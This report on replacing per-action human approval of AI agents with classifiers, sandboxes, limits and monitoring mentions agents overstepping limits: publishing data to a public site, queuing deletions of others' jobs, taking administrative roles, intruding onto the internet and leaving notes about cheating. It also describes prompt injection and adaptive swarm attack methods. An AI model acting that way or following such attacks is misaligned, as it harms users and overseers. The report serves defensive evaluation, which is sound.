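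Anderson recommends always checking an agent's work with a different model, preferably one from a different family. Even a weaker model can be worth using. If the first reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and the second misses 20 percent, and their misses are independent, together they miss 2 percent (0.10 × 0.20). Adding a copy of the first reviewer that misses exactly the same errors would leave the rate at 10 percent.

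Two reviewers that use different models are not independent if they rely on the same faulty evidence. Suppose a database agent leaves two years out of an applicant's work history, and two reviewers using models from different companies check the orchestrator's summary against the agent's report. Both will find that the summary matches. To catch the error, at least one of them would need to read the original record, which strict role limits might prevent.

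## What can replace a person approving every action

Premise 5 is that people or software catch or reverse any remaining harm without a person approving each action. Reviewing agents are one way to make it true. A substitute for human approval can be imperfect, because it only has to protect a company about as well as that approval does, and people seem to be poor at approving actions.

### How much human approval catches

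Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a test environment with an agent that asked permission for its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

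Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model decides, in place of the user, whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The published figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both auto mode and a person, 110 dangerous commands would have gone through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. Adding a person would have stopped only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

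Anthropic has an interest in the result because auto mode is its product. The testers were also not protecting their own systems, and someone who would have to rebuild a deleted database might read more carefully. Even so, Anthropic's real users also approve 97 percent of permission requests, though a careful reviewer would approve most of them too because most commands are harmless. It is more telling that 62 percent of users have either turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. A company may believe that its staff approve every action when many staff members are no longer asked.

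Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

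### When approval is still worth its cost

Even an inattentive reviewer can be worth paying if the possible loss is large enough. Approval pays for itself when

*share of requests that are harmful* × *share of those the reviewer catches* × *loss from each* > *cost of one approval*.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that each approval costs $1 of staff time, and that the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of harmful requests, as the testers did. Approval is then worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than about $7,400. The reviewer adds much less if an automatic check has already screened the requests. The testers caught 6 of the 1,053 harmful commands that auto mode allowed. At that catch rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, a harmful action would have to cost more than about $175,000 for approval to be worthwhile.

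The loss in this calculation is whatever remains after the company has repaired the damage. An edit to a draft causes almost no lasting loss, but deleting an archive with no backup or sending a large payment to a stranger may cause a total loss. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

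People may also review requests better when they get fewer of them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of calls by its customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who approves only irreversible calls would see about 8 requests per 1,000 calls. A sandbox can remove many of the other requests, because a command that cannot reach anything important doesn't need approval. Forkast reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent.

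Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of requests to run a single command. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. It does suggest that reviewers will think about a decision that is rare and easy to understand. Reducing the number of requests won't be enough on its own, though, because even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands.

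Requiring approval for listed actions does not prevent an action that nobody listed, such as the tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. A reviewer may also be unable to see the danger from the request. In the contract renewal example, the account manager might see an ordinary offer addressed to a customer's purchasing department, with no sign that the address came from an attacker.

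### What each substitute can catch

The other substitutes act at different times, and each leaves a different gap.

| Substitute | When it acts | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Before each action | Dangerous calls that the user didn't ask for | Calls that look authorized; false statements in permitted messages |
| Approval for listed actions | Before those actions | Listed actions whose danger is visible | Unlisted actions; hidden dangers |
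| Spending or rate limit | At the call that would exceed it | Runaway repetition | Any harm within the limit |
| Delayed or reversible change | Before the effect becomes permanent | Errors that someone notices in time | Leaked information; changes that others have already acted on |
| Stop control | When a person or program triggers it | The rest of a run that is going wrong | Everything that has already happened |
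| Monitoring afterwards | Minutes to months later | Repeated errors and patterns across runs | A single permanent harm |

### Automatic checks before each action

A fixed policy such as ScopeGate's can refuse a payment to an unlisted account, but nobody can list every acceptable shell command. Auto mode uses a language model to judge these less predictable actions. Anthropic described the process when it introduced the feature in March 2026:

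1. The software allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the user's project, because version control keeps the earlier copy.
2. For other actions, including shell commands and the creation of subagents, a classifier makes a quick decision and leans toward blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.
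4. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software turns to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Text on a malicious web page therefore cannot reach it directly, and the agent cannot give it reasons to allow an exception.

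On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full process blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The quick decision alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the real cases but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A company that values safety over speed could choose a stricter setting than Anthropic did.

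False blocks matter more when nobody is present. At a rate of 0.4 percent, an unattended run of 5,000 harmless actions would trigger 20 blocks on average, enough to end the run.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall. The company acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

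Consent is even harder to judge in a pipeline, because a subagent treats the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user. If the orchestrator has misunderstood the task or followed an attacker's text, the subagent's actions will look authorized to a classifier that has only the subagent's conversation. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the task can still be compared with the user's request. When the subagent finishes, auto mode reviews everything it did. If that review finds a problem, the orchestrator gets the result with a warning attached.

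The check at delegation could have caught the orchestrator in the renewal example when it asked for other customers' prices. The check on return is less useful against false information. The subagents that accepted forged records in Wang and Mannby's experiment had only read files and reported on them, so a review of their actions would probably have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's engineers use auto mode by default, and the company gives three examples of actions that auto mode has blocked. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs. In the third, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. In each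 case the agent had a legitimate task and was using a tool that its role needed, so limiting tools by role would not have blocked the action.

Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, has since spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement is less likely to have come only from fixing specific examples.

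Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. This is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts without review and in 5.83 percent with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The review therefore prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

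A check that compares an action with the user's wishes can also fail if an attacker fools the user. Forkast describes a test in which a researcher's phishing message got an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The agent read a file of cloud credentials and sent the contents out. The instruction came from the user, so there was no mismatch to detect. Auto mode's classifier is now supposed to refuse some actions, including sending secrets to outside addresses, even if the user asks for them.

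### Why the timing of a review matters

Suppose that at 2:00 p.m., one agent in a customer service pipeline mistakenly overwrites a customer's delivery address and another pays a $400 refund into a stranger's account. A reviewer reads the log at 3:00 and finds both mistakes. The company can restore the address from the record's history, and if nothing has shipped yet, the customer may never know. The payment was just as easy to find, but the money is gone and the company can only ask for it back.

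Review after an action prevents harm only if

*time to notice* + *time to intervene* < *time until the harm is permanent*.

The harm from the address becomes permanent when the next parcel leaves, perhaps the following morning, but the harm from the refund was already permanent at 2:00. If the company held all refunds for two hours before paying them, the same reviewer could cancel this one at 3:00, an hour before the payment went out.

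Many actions can be delayed this way. An email can wait in an outbox, and a cloud provider can keep deleted data for a few days, as Railway now does more widely after the loss of PocketOS's database. Programmers already stage their changes, so an agent can prepare one without altering the live software. According to Anthropic, a team at Adobe has agents build and check pages for the company's website in auto mode, and engineers then review and approve the finished changes instead of each command.

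A delay is useful only if someone reviews the change before it takes effect. It also doesn't prevent harm that occurs while the agent is preparing the change, such as revealing a confidential price in a web search. Reversing an edit doesn't undo the effects of decisions people have already based on it. Restoring an applicant's correct work history is easy, but it doesn't help if the company rejected the applicant the day before and they have since taken another job.

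### Spending limits and stop controls

Limits on spending or on the number of calls need no judgment and take effect immediately. For repeated small losses, they set a maximum:

*largest loss* = *limit per hour* × *hours until someone notices*.

With a limit of $1,000 an hour, a company that reads its logs hourly could lose $1,000 to fraudulent refunds. If the fraud began on Friday evening and nobody checked for 60 hours, the loss could reach $60,000. The designer therefore has to set the hourly limit based on the longest realistic gap between reviews, or add a cap on total refunds that stops them until somebody renews it. This calculation doesn't work for harm that a single call can do, such as sending an email that contains the whole customer list.

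A stop control ends a run that has started to go wrong. Auto mode's limit of 20 blocks is an automatic stop control, so unlike a stop button, it doesn't need a person watching. However, it counts only actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous, so an agent that does harm without triggering any blocks can continue.

Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the whole pipeline, because subagents may still be running and other services may have queued calls. Revoking the agents' credentials at the gateway is more reliable, because later calls then fail whichever agent makes them. This can still leave work half-finished, for example when one agent has deleted an old record and another has not yet written the new one. A stop can also come too late, as it probably would have for PocketOS's database.

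### Monitoring afterwards

Reviewing finished work is best suited to errors that repeat. In the earlier example, the applicant pipeline misstated one person's experience every working day. Suppose someone compares a random tenth of the summaries with the original records and always recognizes an error. The chance of finding at least one within 22 working days is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 percent.

The company would then probably learn of the problem after about a month, with around 22 people affected, and could correct most of those summaries. The same sampling would have a 90 percent chance of missing a single disastrous message.

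Software can review everything instead of a sample, but it may not receive all the records. Anthropic found three of the four intrusions by its Claude models when an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a group of tests in which Claude also had access. Anthropic came across them in August 2026 while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, and they contained the fourth intrusion, from January of that year.

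The wider search that followed shows how automatic review can cover very large numbers of records. Simple software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. Such a search finds only what its designers know to look for, but once they learn of a new kind of failure, they can search old records for it.

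The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) decided that it could not rely on later review for its most dangerous tests, and paused them after agents in its evaluations acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI combined isolation with live monitoring because either safeguard may fail.

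### A thousand agents without human approval

Anthropic combined several of these substitutes when it had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the run, which took 28.7 hours. No researcher directed the work, and the only prompts during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent of how much time was left.

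Having a person approve every action would have been impractical. If each agent had run only one command a minute and each approval had taken ten seconds, about 167 people would have had to work without a break for all 28.7 hours.

The agents had to prove the theorem and 59 intermediate steps. They started with definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof and 47 smaller results from an earlier version. That version had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, although the earlier work had given it a head start.

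Several layers of protection replaced human approval:

- Each agent worked in its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine, without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database.
- A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. This was stricter than auto mode as Anthropic first released it, which let edits inside a project through unchecked.
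- A separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards.
- When an agent submitted a proof, a grading program tested it with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

Separate machines also kept the agents from disrupting one another's work. When Anthropic had earlier run about 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

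The run is good evidence that a large team can do long and difficult work without human approval, but role limits played almost no part in it. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers, but only their prompts differed. They all had the same shell, editor, repository and database. If an agent had gone wrong, the sandbox and the classifier would have had to contain it, because roles didn't limit which tools an agent could use.

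The design also did not prevent agents from misleading one another. All of them used the database to claim tasks and share notes, so a false note could have reached the whole team. The agents in OpenAI's July tests had used a shared service similarly, to leave one another notes about cheating. A false note was much less dangerous in this design because the agents could not reach the internet, and Lean would have rejected a mistake in the mathematics.

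Few business tasks have these advantages. The proof team had no customers to email and no strangers' messages to read, and it could discard a failed attempt and lose only some computing time. A pipeline that summarizes job applicants has to handle personal data and contact people, and no program can determine whether its summary of a career is fair. A company could copy the sandboxes and the classifier, but it would still need some other way to find wrong answers.

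### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Automatic checks and later reviews both depend on being able to tell what an agent is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability, and explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or a human review. The monitor, often another language model, may examine the agent's tool calls, the reasoning the agent writes down before acting, or both.

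In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute based this conclusion partly on its own pre-release tests of models. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

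A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning may miss more if that reasoning becomes less informative. Auto mode's classifier is less exposed to this problem because it ignores the reasoning and judges the action. But the reasoning can reveal a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent, so Anthropic considers monitoring reasoning and judging actions complementary. If the reasoning reveals less, checks on actions will have to catch more by themselves.

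For premise 5, this means a company can't rely indefinitely on one measurement of its monitor. A monitor that catches 90 percent of one model's harmful actions may catch a smaller share of its successor's, even if the monitor and the rest of the pipeline stay the same. Sandboxes and spending limits are less affected because they restrict an agent without interpreting its actions, though a more capable model may find a flaw in them.

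### What organizations do now

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organizations now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

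Substitutes for human approval have not kept pace with the use of agents. Although 84 percent of respondents said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. An organization that cannot do this may be unable to find the harm it is supposed to catch under premise 5. Three in four respondents had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported an agent taking an action that nobody had approved.

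The survey also suggests that companies often drop approval without relying on role limits. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining exactly what an agent may do, the least common answer. Many of the others may set such limits too, since they could choose only two controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

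### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for human oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the applicant pipeline could well be one of them.

The article requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and autonomy. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The testers who approved dangerous commands illustrate why a right to refuse is not enough. The article goes further for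 one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where it generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2028.

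Once the rules apply, a company using the applicant pipeline could still let it query the database and message Julie without a person approving each call. But someone would have to be able to correct a misleading summary, overturn a rejection and shut the pipeline down, and would need to know enough about what the agents had done to tell when to step in.

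## What tests of role-limited pipelines have and have not shown

Before a company lets its agents act without human approval, it needs evidence that the remaining safeguards work. It can establish some of the facts by reading a configuration file but can only estimate others from tests, and a test in which every attack fails is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Proof, inspection and estimates

The database's access rules determine whether the notification agent in the applicant pipeline can read the database. An administrator can check this by reading the rules and then trying a query with the agent's own credential. The result doesn't depend on anything the model has read, and it holds until somebody changes the rules or finds a flaw in the database software.

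Software like SEAgent can search the paths between a pipeline's tools and confirm that none matches a listed forbidden pattern, but it can't detect a harm that nobody described. If a designer had listed only stolen data and unauthorized payments, the software would have found no problem with an agent that could send false tips to the police.

A mathematical proof can cover every text an attacker might write, which no number of test attacks could do. However, the proof for multi-CaMeL applies to the protocol, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software may not always enforce it.

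Nobody knows how to prove that a model will resist manipulation, so testers have to attack it and count how often they succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

### How to read a zero

With multi-CaMeL, none of MultiAgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded against any model. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

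(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 949 attacks, the bound is 0.32 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious. When no attacks succeed, its upper end is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 0.40 percent here. At that upper limit, about 40 in 10,000 similar attacks would succeed.

| Test with no successes | Attempts | Simple bound | Wilson bound |
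|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate against a model that revised its calls | 29 | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, for each model | 949 | 0.32% | 0.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against OMNI-LEAK's email attack | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% |

A company would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds.

The bounds assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. The 949 attacks have only 35 different goals, so many of them repeat the same malicious request in a different task. If a model's response depended only on the goal, the test would have 35 independent attempts, and the simple bound would rise to about 8 percent. The right figure is probably between the original bound and 8 percent.

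The bounds also apply only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have good reason to try others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data when Naik and colleagues' attack used email, but it leaked data in 0.2 to 1.3 percent of trials when the attack used a public table, well above either bound.

The 10 percent bound probably overstates the risk for ScopeGate. Anyone can read its code and confirm that an unlisted account fails the check, so the 29 failed attempts add little. Mellafe Zuvic presents them as evidence about one attacker with a fixed budget, "not a universal proof."

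A low attack success rate can also come from agents that refuse tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because the tasks resemble a well-known security test. An agent that refuses a task has little opportunity to carry out an attack, so the attack success rate means little without the task completion rate.

### What happens when attackers adapt

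Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose attack texts, score the results, and select and revise the most promising texts. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, Spotlighting, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can more easily recognize its source. Attacks on it succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time with a benchmark's fixed texts and more than 95 percent of the time with adapted ones.

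On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while human contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

All 12 defenses protect a single model, and none limits which tools it can call, so the results don't show that role limits fail. They do show that a low score against fixed attacks can mean little, and most tests of pipelines have used fixed attacks. Paul and Nandy are an exception because they revised their payloads.

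Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and put the success rate of adaptive attacks against leading defenses above 85 percent. They ran no experiments and relied heavily on Nasr and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation. Some of their figures also differ from those in the original, with 89 percent rather than 71 for the filter PIGuard and 78 percent rather than more than 90 for Google's filter Model Armor. The number of defenses is 18 in the review's abstract but 12 in its introduction. The review's general conclusion fits the original evidence, but its figures are unreliable.

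### What competitions have found

Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public competition in which many people attacked the same agents. They made more than 2 million attempts in a month and broke every agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. In each scenario, a single agent was partway through a task, such as checking a user's email, and the contestant wrote part of a text that the agent was about to read. To succeed, the contestant usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

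The 464 contestants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 3.2 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

These rates could be higher or lower than the success rates of real attacks. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which would be true of few real attackers. But the official rates counted an attack as successful only if it was also hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

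Some attacks also worked on many models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44 to 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model. Giving different roles to different models may help catch independent errors, but it could do little against attacks that work across models.

### Results for current models

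These models date from 2025, and newer ones resist such attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2 to 3 percent.

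In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77 percent of those hidden in content that agents process, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A pipeline that reads outside documents is exposed mainly to hidden attacks.

The measured failure rate depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's failure rate in a Gray Swan test as 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the failure rate after 100 would be 99 percent. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, and testers can't predict a persistent attacker's success rate from the rate for one attempt.

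The clearest evidence that attackers are improving too comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 agents worked together to find text that would get a single target agent to make a tool call unrelated to its task. The attacking agents shared notes, could look up the best attempts so far, and could test up to 320 texts in each of 100 scenarios. The researchers turned off the defenses outside the target model. The table shows the results with Gemini 4 Argon as the target.

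| Attacking model | Texts tested per scenario | Scenarios in which Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | Up to 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 150 | 87 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 | 66 of 100 |

A company that had tested only with the Flash models would have seen no successes in 100 scenarios and calculated an upper bound of 3 to 4 percent on the attack success rate. A stronger attacker broke 13 percent of the scenarios with the same number of attempts, and 34 percent with about twice as many. It was better at making the unwanted call look like a step the user's task required.

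Three leading models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the full attack in only one scenario.

The experiment may overstate the danger. The unwanted calls were harmless, such as recording health readings during a tutoring booking, and a model might have refused some dangerous ones. The attackers also received a score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a company's pipeline would rarely get. But an outsider who knows which model the company uses could practice on a copy.

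These competitions and model tests all involved single agents. In a role-limited pipeline, an attack may have to remain effective after an agent summarizes it and work without a forbidden tool, which could make success less likely. But a summary can also remove signs that would have helped the next agent detect the attack. Nobody can calculate the success rate of attacks on a pipeline from these figures, so its operator has to test the whole pipeline.

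### What an operator has to check

Agents may have broader permissions than the design specifies. To check this in the applicant pipeline, the operator should use each agent's credential to try actions it shouldn't allow, such as deleting a test record with the database agent's account or emailing an outside address from the notification agent's. The operator should also list the tools available in a running session, because an omission in the configuration can give an agent more tools than the designer intended.

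Next, the operator needs a map of every path text can take between agents, including shared files, memory and outside websites where one agent can write and another can read. One way to find unexpected paths is to put a distinctive, harmless phrase in a fictional applicant's record, run ordinary tasks, and search all prompts, messages and files for it. A model may drop the phrase when it summarizes, so failing to find it somewhere doesn't prove that no path leads there.

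Tests of argument checks should include values that have the right form but the wrong meaning, such as a valid email address that belongs to a stranger. They should also include missing, enormous and malformed values, since such tests exposed ScopeGate's NaN error. The operator then has to trace where the approved values come from and confirm that no agent can add to them.

A check can also fail to run, so the operator should switch off the policy service, let a credential expire, and confirm that the pipeline refuses calls. Watching what the agents do after a refusal is also useful, because an orchestrator may ask another agent to reach the same goal by a different route, or leave a task half-finished.

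All of this needs repeating whenever a tool, model or role changes. One new tool can connect two agents that could not exchange text before. Replacing a model with a cheaper one can remove much of the resistance to attack. With up to 150 texts per scenario, the attacking swarm running Gemini 4 Argon failed in 87 scenarios against Argon but in only 34 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tests of the models go out of date even when the pipeline stays the same, because attackers get better models. These tests should be repeated on a schedule, using a current model as the attacker. *AutoPI* (2026) adds that a test can overstate a model's robustness if it omits even one attack technique, so a repeat should include new techniques as well as new texts.

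### The missing experiment

The argument for unsupervised pipelines implies that once role limits are in place, having a person approve each action prevents little additional harm. An experiment could test this by comparing role-limited pipelines with and without that approval. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison, though several each cover part of it.

Paul and Nandy attacked a pipeline with and without role limits, and Anthropic compared human approval with an automatic check, but neither study varied both role limits and human approval. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the same ordinary tasks before and after dividing the tools among specialized agents. Without attacks or CaMeL, the five models completed an average of 71.0 percent of the tasks as single agents and 71.7 percent as pipelines. Role limits may therefore cause little loss of completed work, although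 each model's result has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 percentage points.

A full experiment would run the same tasks in four versions of one pipeline:

| | Nobody approves actions | A person approves each consequential action |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has every tool | Version A | Version B |
| Each agent has only its role's tools | Version C | Version D |

Comparing C with D would show how much approval adds to role limits, and comparing B with C would show which safeguard works better alone. All four versions should use the same agents, models and prompts. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of role limits might come from dividing the work differently. A third column, with an automatic check in place of the person, would test the alternative that many companies would use.

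Each version needs its own adaptive attackers, both people and software, with the same budget and full knowledge of the design. Reusing texts written to beat version A would make the other versions look safer than they are. Some runs should have no attacker, because agents also cause harm by mistake.

In a test, the people approving actions should work full shifts in which nearly all requests are harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many requests, so a short session would make human approval look more effective than it is.

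The researchers would count the runs that end in severe harm and the tasks that the pipeline completes correctly. They should define severe harm in advance, for example as a confidential record leaving the company, a payment to the wrong account or a permanent loss of data. Software can then check the simulated accounts and databases after each run. This is more reliable than asking a model to grade the outcome, since Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool model graders too.

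Because severe harm should be rare, the experiment would have to be large. Suppose 1 percent of attacked runs in version C end in severe harm, and human approval halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,700 attacked runs in each version, and more if many runs share a scenario. At ten approvals per run and ten seconds per approval, reviewers would spend about 130 hours on version D. A much smaller experiment might find no difference between C and D even if approval prevented half of the severe harm.
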